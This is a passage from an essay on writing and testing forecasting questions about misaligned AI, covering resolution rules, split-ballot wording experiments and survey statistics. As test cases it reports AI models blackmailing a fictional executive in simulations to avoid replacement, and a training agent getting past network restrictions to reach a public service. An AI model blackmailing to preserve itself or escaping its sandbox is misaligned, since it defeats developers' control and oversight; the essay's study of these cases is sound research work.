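By December 2, 2025, the institute had reworded the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits another critic, titotal, with playing an important part in persuading the institute and with giving the fullest explanation of the error. The correction makes the report accurate, but the panelists' own probabilities remain unknown because the survey didn't ask for them.

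A vote on whether some future disaster was due to misalignment would have the same problem, but worse, because forecasters would have to predict how people will use a disputed word. One forecaster might give a disaster involving a misaligned AI a probability of 20%, but see only a 50% chance that the panel would call it misalignment. Another might give such a disaster 5%, expect the panel to recognize it, and see a further 5% chance that the panel will apply the word to some other failure. Both would report about 10%, even though the first thinks a disaster involving a misaligned AI is four times as likely, because they expect the panel to use the word differently.

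The way people use a word can also change while the world stays much the same. Traders on Polymarket bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. When he wore a smart jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organizations did not call it a suit, and the voters ruled no. He kept wearing borderline outfits over the following months, and the media began to call them suits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the voters changed sides several times before settling on no. Journalists and experts may also come to use "misaligned" more loosely, or avoid it if courts attach liability to it, and either change alone would shift a forecast of their verdict. An organizer who wants to score forecasts by a vote should therefore also ask forecasters what they themselves believe.

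### Three incidents under three sets of rules

Resolvers can find many of these problems before a question opens by applying its rules to events that have already happened. Commenters on prediction markets do this informally. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* counts deaths from "agentic" AI and lists the method for identifying them as "TBD". A commenter asked whether a hundred deaths from errors by AI medical assistants would be enough, or whether an AI had to blow up an office building. On another Manifold market, about AI agents doing serious damage to a major company, a commenter gave the example of a bug in a coding agent's work. In response, the creator added a clause excluding bugs that a human reviewer had approved.

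The same exercise is useful for the rules of three questions discussed earlier: the rogue AI market, the question about shutting down a power-seeking system, and the market on a loss of control that costs over $100 million. The first test case is a set of simulations Anthropic published in 2025, in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

The second case is OpenAI's pause of September 2026. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in training, which should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, got past its restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools, until it had fixed and tested its controls.

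The third case is an invented but ordinary outage in which a company's AI coding agent makes a faulty change and customers can't use the service for a day. Deadlines do not matter in the table.

| Rules | Simulated blackmail | OpenAI's pause | Coding agent's outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI (Manifold) | Unclear, the victim was fictional | Probably no, without significant harm | Literally yes if the harm is significant, but no sign of a harmful goal |
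| Shutdown after power-seeking (McCaslin and colleagues) | Literally yes, once the developer retires the model | Arguable, depends on whether stopping a run disables a system | Probably no |
| Loss of control over $100 million (Manifold) | No, no damage | No, unless the cost of the pause counts | Depends on the sum, and on whether a bug is a loss of control |

The Manifold rogue AI market lists blackmail as an example, but the chatbot has to be able to carry out its threat against real users. A simulated threat could still be an "attempt", particularly if the model believed the situation was real. The market was still open in July 2025, weeks after Anthropic first reported such behavior, so its creator had presumably not counted it. The shutdown-resistance market would exclude the simulations both because they are simulations and because researchers set out to provoke the behavior. The power-seeking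 question has neither exclusion. A model that tried to manipulate an imaginary executive in a test has arguably shown one of the listed behaviors, and its developer will eventually switch it off in favor of a newer one.

OpenAI's pause comes much closer to what the power-seeking question was about. The agent got around a limit that its developers had set, and they stopped the run because of it. But the rules require an attempt "to disable or destroy" the system, and OpenAI may have meant only to interrupt it. The company's statement was about its own security, in particular a "gap in our controls over network restrictions", and leaves open whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule or just tried whatever helped with its search task. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in October the company ended internet access for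 frontier models in training after a series of incidents. The models kept training under tighter limits, and the question has no category for that response.

The Manifold loss-of-control market counts "financial losses" without saying whose, and idle computers at a leading AI company are expensive. A trader could argue that the time lost in the pause was damage from uncontrolled behavior. Another could answer that OpenAI chose to pause, so the behavior did not directly cause the loss.

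An engineer may have approved the faulty change behind the outage after a quick look. The loss-of-control market has no rule about review, so whether the outage counts could depend on how much the resolver blames the engineer's rushed approval.

Most of the doubtful cells in the table come from ordinary gaps in the wording about simulations, pauses, losses and approvals, and have little to do with an AI's hidden goals. A writer could have closed each gap with one sentence.

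### A near miss in June 2026

An event can also miss a clear rule by one detail. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued a directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the directive did not count.

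The resolver judged this easily, and the narrow wording captured a real disagreement. Some forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its publication, and the directive fitted their view. But someone who knew only that experts gave a 50% chance of a government restricting an AI release by 2030 would probably think it had now happened.

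The writers might have found the gap in a rehearsal in May by taking the event they had in mind and changing one detail at a time. The government might act after the release instead of before it, block only foreign users, or persuade the company to hold the model back without an order. The writers could have decided whether each variation should count and, if they were unsure, asked about both versions.

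### Redrafting the rules

The test cases suggest a short list of things to settle in any question about misaligned AI:

- whether behavior in a simulation counts, and whether it matters that researchers tried to provoke it
- which responses by the developer count, such as a pause, a deletion or a new restriction, and whether the behavior must be the reason for them
- whose losses count, including the developer's own
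- whether a person's approval of the harmful step excludes the event
- how the question resolves if nobody can establish what the AI was trying to do
- how long the resolver waits for investigations, and whether later findings can change the ruling

The rule for resolving cases with unknown motives has a large effect on the forecast. If doubtful cases resolve no, as in the shutdown-resistance market, the forecast will be lower than the forecaster's estimate of the danger, because some real cases will lack proof. If they resolve N/A, the forecast stays closer to that estimate, but the organizers can't score forecasts on the events they most wanted to learn about.

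The power-seeking question could become "By the end of 2030, will an AI developer permanently stop training or running a system that cost at least $5 million, mainly because the system got around a limit set by its developers or users, outside any test meant to provoke this?" The simulated blackmail would not count, and neither would retiring an old model. The outage would count only if the agent had got around a limit and the developer abandoned the agent for that reason. OpenAI's case would depend on whether the company ever restarted the run it stopped, which OpenAI could state.

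The new version also has a weakness, because a developer embarrassed by the incident could give another reason for the shutdown. A panel could decide the real reason, but forecasters would then again have to predict the panel's ruling.

At least two people should independently apply the draft to the test cases. Where their rulings differ, the wording needs revision. They should also hold back a few incidents until the redraft is finished, since rules adjusted to fit three cases may fail on a fourth. The final rulings can then go into the background material as worked examples, so that forecasters and the resolver start from the same precedents.

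## Testing whether a change of wording changes the answers

Trying a question's rules on past incidents shows how resolvers would apply them, but forecasters may understand the same text differently or react to parts of it that don't affect the ruling. A survey organizer can check for such reactions with a split-ballot experiment, in which random subsets of respondents get different wordings of one question. Researchers have run several of these experiments with questions about AI. The effects range from nothing measurable to a factor of 750,000, and the largest came with a change in the answer scale, which doesn't alter the meaning of "misaligned" or "extinction".

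### How a split ballot works

Suppose an organizer wants to know whether "rogue AI" draws higher probabilities than "misaligned AI". A computer randomly assigns each respondent one of the two phrases and keeps the rest of the questionnaire the same. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally optimistic and well informed. If their average answers differ by more than chance would usually produce, the wording probably caused the difference. Each respondent sees only one version, so they can't adjust one answer to fit the other.

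The organizer calculates the standard error of the difference between the averages to judge how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ members, and their answers have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average), the standard error is √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂). When the wording has no effect, the averages differ by more than about two standard errors in one survey in twenty.

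Comparing surveys that happen to use different wordings is much less informative. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. They added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and they had respondents choose from seven ranges instead of entering a number. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40% to 60% range, while the median AI researcher had given 5% in 2023.

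The added assumption may have raised the answers. The answer ranges may have raised them too, because the lowest one, under 5%, was labeled "very unlikely or impossible". The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Kestin and Soares list these differences. To isolate the effect of the assumption, they would have had to include it for only a random half of the audience.

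### Three versions of the extinction question

The AI Impacts survey of October 2023 randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that the researchers wanted to learn how concerning different scenarios were, what respondents expected to happen, and how much difference the wording made. They had already used two of the versions in 2022.

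| Cause in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| "Future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
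| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

In 2023 the mean for the control wording was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the general one. The standard error of that gap is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points, so the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.5 points. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that the standard error was 2.7, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in twelve. Both surveys found a gap in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely. Weighting the two gaps by their precision gives a combined gap of 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1.

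The medians exaggerate this effect. The median forecast doubled, from 5% to 10%, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more rose only from 47% with the general wording to 51% with the wording that named loss of control. Respondents like round numbers and hardly anyone chose a figure between 5% and 10%, so this small rise was enough to move the median from one to the other.

The 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.1, and reduced the share of respondents who gave 10% or more from 47% to 41%. A decrease makes sense because the limit excludes later catastrophes.

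### Why a narrower event got a higher probability

The result for the control wording is inconsistent in the same way. Extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also extinction caused by AI advances, because the systems wouldn't exist without those advances. The general question also covers other routes, such as a war fought with obedient AI weapons. Someone who gives 6% to extinction through loss of control and 3% to extinction through misuse should answer 9% to the general question and 6% to the narrower one. On average, however, the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a higher probability than those who were asked the general one.

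One candidate explanation is the conjunction effect, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a broader outcome that includes it. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and asked others about a California earthquake causing such a flood. People gave the earthquake version higher probabilities, although it was only one of the ways such a flood could happen. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may likewise suggest a story that "future AI advances" does not.

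Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, is more general. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, based on how much evidence each description brings to mind. A vague description may cover many possibilities that nobody thinks of. If that happened here, a question that listed several routes to extinction, such as loss of control, misuse and accidents, should get higher answers than the general wording did.

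Some respondents may also have taken the control question to ask how likely extinction would be *if* people could not control advanced AI. A researcher who gives loss of control a 30% probability, and thinks it would end in extinction half the time, should answer 15%. If she read the question as conditional, she would answer 50%. If one respondent in ten gave an answer 35 points higher because of this reading, the mean would rise by 3.5 points, which equals the combined gap.

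The existing data can't separate these explanations, because they all predict a higher average for the control wording. Another version of the question could help by asking for the probability "that people will become unable to control advanced AI and that this will cause human extinction". This wording rules out the conditional reading but keeps the story of how extinction happens, so if the gap disappeared, misreading would be the likely cause.

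### Wording and the variance in answers

A gap of 3.2 points is a fifth of the mean for the general wording, but small compared with the disagreement within each group. Statisticians compare the two by adding up squared distances from the averages. The sum between the two groups is (1,321 × 661/1,982) × 3.2², or about 4,500, and the sum within them is 1,320 × 23² + 660 × 26², or about 1,144,000. The choice between these wordings therefore accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in answers. Adding the version with the 100-year limit raises the share to about 0.6%.

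The calculation measures the effect of replacing one text with another, not how differently people read the same text, so it doesn't show that definitions explain less than 1% of the disagreement about AI risk. Suppose half the respondents are asked about "misaligned AI" and half about "rogue AI". Within each group, half the people count misuse and answer 20%, while the rest exclude it and answer 2%. Both groups average 11%, so the change of phrase has no effect, even though every difference between respondents comes from what they count.

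Comparing versions also can't detect the effect of wording they share. All three extinction questions mention "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so an effect of that phrase would raise or lower all three averages. The same applies to an assumption that every respondent sees, because there is no comparison group without it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them took an "existential-risk perspective". He also noted that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Random assignment balances the groups that answer each version, but it doesn't correct for people who refuse to take part.

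### An extra example, and a change from tasks to occupations

AI Impacts also tested a change in a definition. It asked respondents how much society should prioritize "AI safety research", which it defined and illustrated with four examples, including research on long-term existential risks. In 2023 a random half of the respondents saw a fifth example, research on identifying and reducing bias in AI models. The ratings from the two halves differed by only 0.03 standard deviations (*p* = 0.56, 1,329 respondents), although the fifth example might have broadened the concept a good deal, since many people treat work on bias and work on extinction as separate fields. AI Impacts combined the two sets of ratings.

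With a sample of this size, the data make an effect of more than about 0.14 standard deviations unlikely. The gap between the two main extinction wordings was 0.13 standard deviations, so the test could narrowly have missed an effect of that size. The rating is also an indirect measure of meaning. If the example led a respondent to start counting bias research, but they thought society neglects it as much as the rest, their rating would not change.

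A much larger gap appeared between the answers to two questions about when machines will outdo people at everything. The combined forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Anyone who thinks of an occupation as a collection of tasks should give similar dates for both.

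The two questions differed in other ways, though. Respondents reached the occupation question after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons and others, and only the task question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. The researchers also suspect that some people thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or estimated when AI would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible. The 69-year gap therefore can't be attributed to any one of these differences. To identify a cause, a split ballot should use versions that differ in only one respect.

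### Changing the answer scale

In 2023, Karger and colleagues reported a far larger effect from a public survey of college graduates that accompanied their existential risk tournament. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Bouchard says the question was about human extinction by 2100, while AI Impacts says it was about existential risk from AI. Either way, both groups estimated the same event, so a difference in definitions is a poor explanation for the gap.

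The scale and the examples changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. Very small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages, so someone who means "almost certainly not" may write 1% or 5%. Examples such as lightning make it easier to give a tiny number, but they may also pull answers towards the examples' probabilities. It isn't obvious which median is closer to what the respondents believed.

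Experts may be less susceptible to the effect. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that its size had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably influenced the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities. AI Impacts has some indirect evidence about experts. Researchers who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. If more experience with small probabilities lowered people's answers, the first group's median should have been the lower one. But this is weak evidence, because people who are worried about AI also tend to think about it more.

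AI researchers' answers depend on the form of the question. For every milestone, AI Impacts asked half of them how likely it was to be reached by certain years, and asked the other half in what year it would reach certain probabilities. Both groups read the same definition of machines that outperform people at every task, but the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second.

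Another pair of questions in the same survey is harder to interpret. All respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, and gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Answers to the general extinction question averaged 16.2%, although extinction and severe disempowerment seem to be only some of the extremely bad outcomes. Dividing 100% among five options may have lowered the first figure. But the gap was smaller in 2022, when the same two formats produced averages of 14% and 15.7%, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

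LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, may provide better evidence. In a November 2025 reply to Bouchard, Connacher Murphy distinguished the difficulty of eliciting very low probabilities from framing in general, which Murphy sees as mainly a matter of phrasing. Murphy also said that the LEAP surveys include tests of framing and of how they collect answers, with results to follow. Bouchard had argued for such tests because nobody can tell from a single version of a question how much its wording biases the answers.

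### Describing AI as if it had a mind

Words such as "attempts" and "rogue" describe an AI system as if it had a mind, and a question writer might worry that such words make people more afraid of losing control of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a related idea on 815 Americans recruited online. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

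The articles covered either large language models or recommendation systems, and each set came in two versions. For example, one version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". One question asked participants how far they agreed that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems.

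Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor can therefore favor the hypothesis of no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to reject it. The results on loss of control favored no effect for both technologies combined and for recommendation systems alone, but were inconclusive for language models alone. The inconclusive result is probably the most relevant to forecasting questions, since most worries about losing control concern systems built on language models.

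A fifth group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became clearly worse, so one reading session can change some views. Their result on loss of control was also inconclusive. The group had only 97 members, and the statements about control were different before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to interpret. Since even articles about catastrophe produced no clear change in this measure, it may have been too insensitive to detect a subtle change of style.

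The experiment also varied the articles and kept the questions the same, so it is better evidence about a forecasting question's background material than about the question itself. In the question, such words can change which events count.

### Putting two wordings to the same people

An organizer can also ask everyone both questions. In May 2021 an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk at several organizations, including OpenAI. About 117 people received the survey and 44 responded. Both questions were about how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, but each gave a different cause. One cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and the other was AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended", which is close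 to a definition of misalignment.

The mean was about 30% for the first question and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. Excluding one person who gave ranges, 29 of 43 people gave the second question a higher probability, nine gave both the same, and five gave the second a lower one. A split ballot would have shown the difference in averages but not that five people gave the second question a lower probability.

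Asking the same people twice also takes far fewer respondents than asking two separate groups, because each person's general optimism or pessimism cancels out. The average difference in this survey was 10 points, with a standard error of 2.3. With two separate groups of 43 and the same spread of answers, the standard error would have been 6.2. Matching this survey's precision would have taken about 300 people in each group.

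The drawback is that respondents can see what the organizer is comparing. Some will make their answers consistent, and others will make them differ because they assume a second question calls for a different number. The two causes in this survey also differed, so a respondent could think the world will do plenty of research but developers will ignore it. The 10-point difference therefore combines beliefs about the two causes with any effect of the wording.

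### Designing a test for "misaligned"

None of these experiments varied the word "misaligned". A test could ask for the probability that, before 2100, one of the following directly causes the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years:

- **Undefined:** "a misaligned AI system"
- **Narrow:** "an AI system pursuing an aim that no developer, operator or user gave it"
- **Broad:** "an AI system acting against human interests, whether or not anyone told it to"
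- **No condition:** "an AI system"

Each respondent would get one version at random, with the same deadline, outcome and answer scale. With this outcome, the narrow event is part of the broad one, which is part of the event with no condition, so the average answer should rise from the narrow version to the broad one to the one with no condition. If the narrow version had the highest average, the extra detail would probably be raising the answers, as may have happened in the AI Impacts control question. If the undefined version had about the same average as the narrow one, most respondents might be reading "misaligned" narrowly, though a mixture of readings and beliefs could produce the same average.

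The number of respondents depends on how small a difference the organizer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two versions, at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about 15.7 × *s*²/*d*² respondents. The standard deviation *s* was about 24 points in the AI Impacts data, which gives these sizes:

| Difference to detect | Respondents per version |
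|---|---|
| 3.2 points, as in the 2023 survey | about 880 |
| 5 points | about 360 |
| 10 points | about 90 |

Four versions with 360 people each would take 1,440 respondents. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had more than that, but most expert panels are much smaller. The 2022 survey, with about 155 people per version, could reliably detect only gaps of nearly 8 points or more. A smaller panel should drop the undefined version or the one with no condition, depending on whether its organizers care more about the word or about the logic.

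Superforecasters' answers need a different measure, because many of their probabilities for AI catastrophes are below 1%. A change from 0.2% to 0.4% doubles the probability but barely moves an average in percentage points. The organizer should compare the logarithms of the odds instead, and decide beforehand how to treat answers of zero. Naming the main comparison in advance also helps. With four versions there are six pairs to compare, so the chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level by chance alone is well above 5%.

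The question should come before any others about AI risk, since respondents could infer from a question about deepfakes or runaway systems what the organizer means by "misaligned". If the survey needs an attention check, the check should come before random assignment. Hou and colleagues tested reading comprehension after assignment and excluded 25 of 200 people from one language-model group and 38 of 200 from the other, which may have made the groups slightly less comparable.

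Once everyone has answered, the survey can show each person a second version and ask again. The first answers provide a clean split ballot, and the second show how individuals change their estimates. Respondents who get the undefined wording must see it first, because nobody can forget a definition they have just read. Another random group should get the same wording twice. One participant in the 2021 survey remarked that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Without this group, the organizer might attribute such changes to the definition.

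## Measuring how much of the spread comes from definitions

A split ballot compares the average answers to different texts, so it can't show how much people who read the same text differed in which events they counted. Measuring that requires more than one answer from each forecaster. An organizer can get these answers in four ways, listed from least work to most: giving everyone the same definition and asking again, having people argue without the disputed word, describing cases and asking which ones count, and asking both how likely separate scenarios are and which of them count. Only the last gives an estimate in percentage points.

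### Asking again under one definition

If two groups disagree only because they count different events, a shared definition should bring their forecasts together. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 partly tests this, because all 22 participants used the same written definition of existential catastrophe for eight weeks.

Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who already disagreed. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The two sides debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarized each other's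 views and then looked for events by 2030 that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The researchers wrote the definition, so the participants shared it but had not negotiated it. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Only two of the 22 participants cited which outcomes the definition covered when explaining a change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the study, published in *Risk Analysis*.

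Participants also forecast less extreme outcomes. One question covered a broad set of harms: extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, or people in the median country rating their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7. The table gives the final medians and three measures of the gap between the groups.

| Outcome | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds |
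|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 5.3 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 | 3.8 |
| Broad set of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Broad set of harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The gap of 5.3 in the top row means that, to reach the concerned group's forecast, a skeptic would need evidence that is about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

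The three measures can change in different directions. Between the top two rows, the gap grew by 11 points, but the ratio fell from 167 to 32. An organizer who chooses the measure after seeing the answers could report either that the groups moved apart or that they moved closer. Points are more useful for comparing expected deaths, and log-odds for judging how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind.

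Both the outcome and the deadline change between the top row and the bottom one, so comparing those rows doesn't show that the groups mostly agree once the question is broad enough. The forecasts for the broad set by 2100 help separate the two effects. In log-odds, the gap shrinks by 4.9, with 3.5 coming from the wider outcome and 1.4 from the longer deadline. In percentage points, widening the outcome increases the gap, and all of the narrowing comes from the longer deadline, since the skeptics expect many of the same harms but later.

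Even the 10-point gap in the bottom row is uncertain. The skeptics' medians for the broad set of outcomes were 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the rest of the thousand years. These add up to almost 40%, which would match the concerned group. But the skeptics' median for the chance that none of these outcomes would happen in 1,000 years was 70%, which leaves 30%. Medians of separate answers don't have to add up, and with 11 people the discrepancy can be large.

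The main result is that the skeptics and the concerned group remained very far apart under a shared definition. The skeptics probably would not have agreed with the concerned group under a broader definition either. Their median for the entire broad set by 2100 was 7.6%, far below the 20% that the concerned group gave to extinction or collapse alone. This argument applies only to disasters that involve mass death or misery, because the broad set leaves out a comfortable life under AI rule.

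The study can't show how much disagreement the definition removed, because the researchers didn't ask participants to forecast "existential catastrophe" before defining it. Measuring this directly would require a first round with the undefined phrase, as in the two-round test proposed for "misaligned". The researchers also selected participants by their forecasts of extinction, an outcome that leaves little to interpret. A definition might remove much more disagreement in a panel that disagreed about "misaligned AI".

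A failure to converge also doesn't show whether the disagreement came from words or beliefs, because people often keep their views after long discussion, whatever the topic. In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues gave participants four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, and neither side materially moved the other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations in their own fields. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated".

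### Arguing without the disputed word

Two people who share a definition may still be arguing about a word in it. The philosopher David Chalmers described a test for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not merely about the word, but if they search hard and find none, it probably was.

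Suppose Ana gives 20% to a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2050, and Ben gives 5%. A moderator bans the words "misaligned", "aligned" and "rogue", and asks them to describe what they expect. Both give 15% to a coup by officers whose AI system obeys them, and 5% to an AI system that kills a million people while resisting everyone who tries to switch it off. Ana had counted both events and Ben only the second, so the gap between their forecasts came entirely from their definitions. If Ana had instead given 15% to the system that resists everyone and 5% to the coup, the ban would have revealed a real disagreement about how AI systems will behave.

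The test takes an hour of conversation and needs no statistics. It fits easily into an adversarial collaboration, where moderators already sit in on the calls. In the 2023 study, each side could summarize the other's best arguments well, so they probably understood them. But a person can repeat an argument accurately while attaching a different meaning to its main term. Asking for the same argument without the term would reveal the difference.

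One weakness is that the replacement words may be just as ambiguous. Ana and Ben could agree that an AI system will "escape control" but mean different things by "control", so the moderator may have to ban that word too. The moderator can't keep doing this forever, and Chalmers allowed for concepts so basic that people can't restate them in simpler terms. He suggested that "ought" may be one. When people have a real disagreement about such a concept, banning the word leaves them unable to state it.

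People disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe if AIs peacefully earned most of the world's resources. If the moderator bans the word "catastrophe", they may still disagree about whether anyone ought to prevent such a future. An organizer would record this difference in values as definitional spread, because it affects which events people count as catastrophes.

The test can also show only that Ana and Ben still disagree about something, not whether that disagreement explains one point of their gap or fourteen. The sentences they come up with can still serve as the cases and scenarios in a larger survey.

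### Asking which cases count

An organizer can find out how each person uses a word by giving everyone the same vignettes, which are short descriptions of cases, and asking which cases count. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described a related method, anchoring vignettes, for a similar problem in survey research. They used a survey about how much say people had in their government. Respondents in China rated their say higher than respondents in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not.

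Respondents also rated several imaginary people on the same scale. One was a man without clean drinking water who can't vote, thinks that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Many Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. King and colleagues replaced each respondent's self-rating with its position among their ratings of the imaginary people, so that it no longer mattered how generously someone used the word "say". On the corrected scale, the Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese ones.

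The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to the imaginary cases as to themselves. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each case the same way, apart from random error. If Chinese readers had imagined that the silent man had influential relatives, the comparison would have failed.

Both assumptions carry over to forecasting. A forecaster must use the same boundary to classify cases as to estimate the probability, which is doubtful if she made the estimate in two minutes and then thought carefully about the cases. All forecasters must also picture the same events, so a vignette should state what the developer intended, what instructions people gave, what the system did and what harm followed. The rank correction doesn't carry over, because misalignment cases don't lie on a single scale. For example,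 a chatbot that a criminal has tricked is not simply more or less misaligned than a recommender that harms its viewers. The organizer instead gets a pattern of yes and no answers for each forecaster.

The five cases used earlier to compare wordings could serve as vignettes. Suppose 20 forecasters classify them with these made-up results:

| Vignette | Counts as misalignment | Doesn't count | Pairs of forecasters who agree |
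|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating agent | 18 | 2 | 81% |
| Tricked model | 5 | 15 | 61% |
| Obedient coup | 8 | 12 | 49% |
| Recommender | 10 | 10 | 47% |
| Deceiver | 19 | 1 | 90% |

Two forecasters chosen at random agree about 66% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Since 60 of the 100 answers were "counts", two people who answered at random at that rate would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a common agreement statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the group achieved. Here it is (66 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.29, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

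Kappa can mislead when the cases are too easy. If the organizer had written five clear cases and 19 of the 20 forecasters had counted each one, pairs would agree 90% of the time. But chance agreement would be 90.5%, so kappa would be slightly below zero even though almost everyone agreed on every case. Because the result depends so much on the choice of cases, the organizer should always publish the counts for each case.

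Vignettes show where people disagree. In this example, a writer would learn that the criteria must address the coup and the recommender but not the deceiver. Pairs of vignettes that differ in a single fact can locate the disagreement more precisely. One version of the coup could state that the developer had banned political use of the system, and the other could omit this. If many more people count the version with the ban, they are basing their answer on the developer's intentions.

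The classifications don't measure how much these disagreements affect the forecasts. The panel splits evenly on how to classify the recommender, but if everyone gives a recommender disaster a probability of 0.01%, that split barely changes the forecasts. A much smaller split over a likely event could account for most of the spread.

### Separating probabilities from definitions

To measure how much definitions affect forecasts, an organizer needs each person to give a probability for every scenario on a fixed list and to say which scenarios count. The scenarios must not overlap, so that their probabilities can be added.

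Suppose two forecasters are asked about the risk of AI takeover this century, with three scenarios listed: AIs seize power violently, AIs gain power peacefully against people's wishes, and people willingly hand power over.

| | Violent takeover | Peaceful takeover | Willing handover | Counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 5% | 10% | 10% | First two | 15% |
| Forecaster 2 | 4% | 8% | 20% | All three | 32% |

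A reader who sees only the two forecasts will think Forecaster 2 is about twice as worried. We can use the scenario probabilities to calculate what each forecaster would have answered with the other's definition.

| Definition | Forecaster 1's beliefs | Forecaster 2's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Without willing handover | 15% | 12% |
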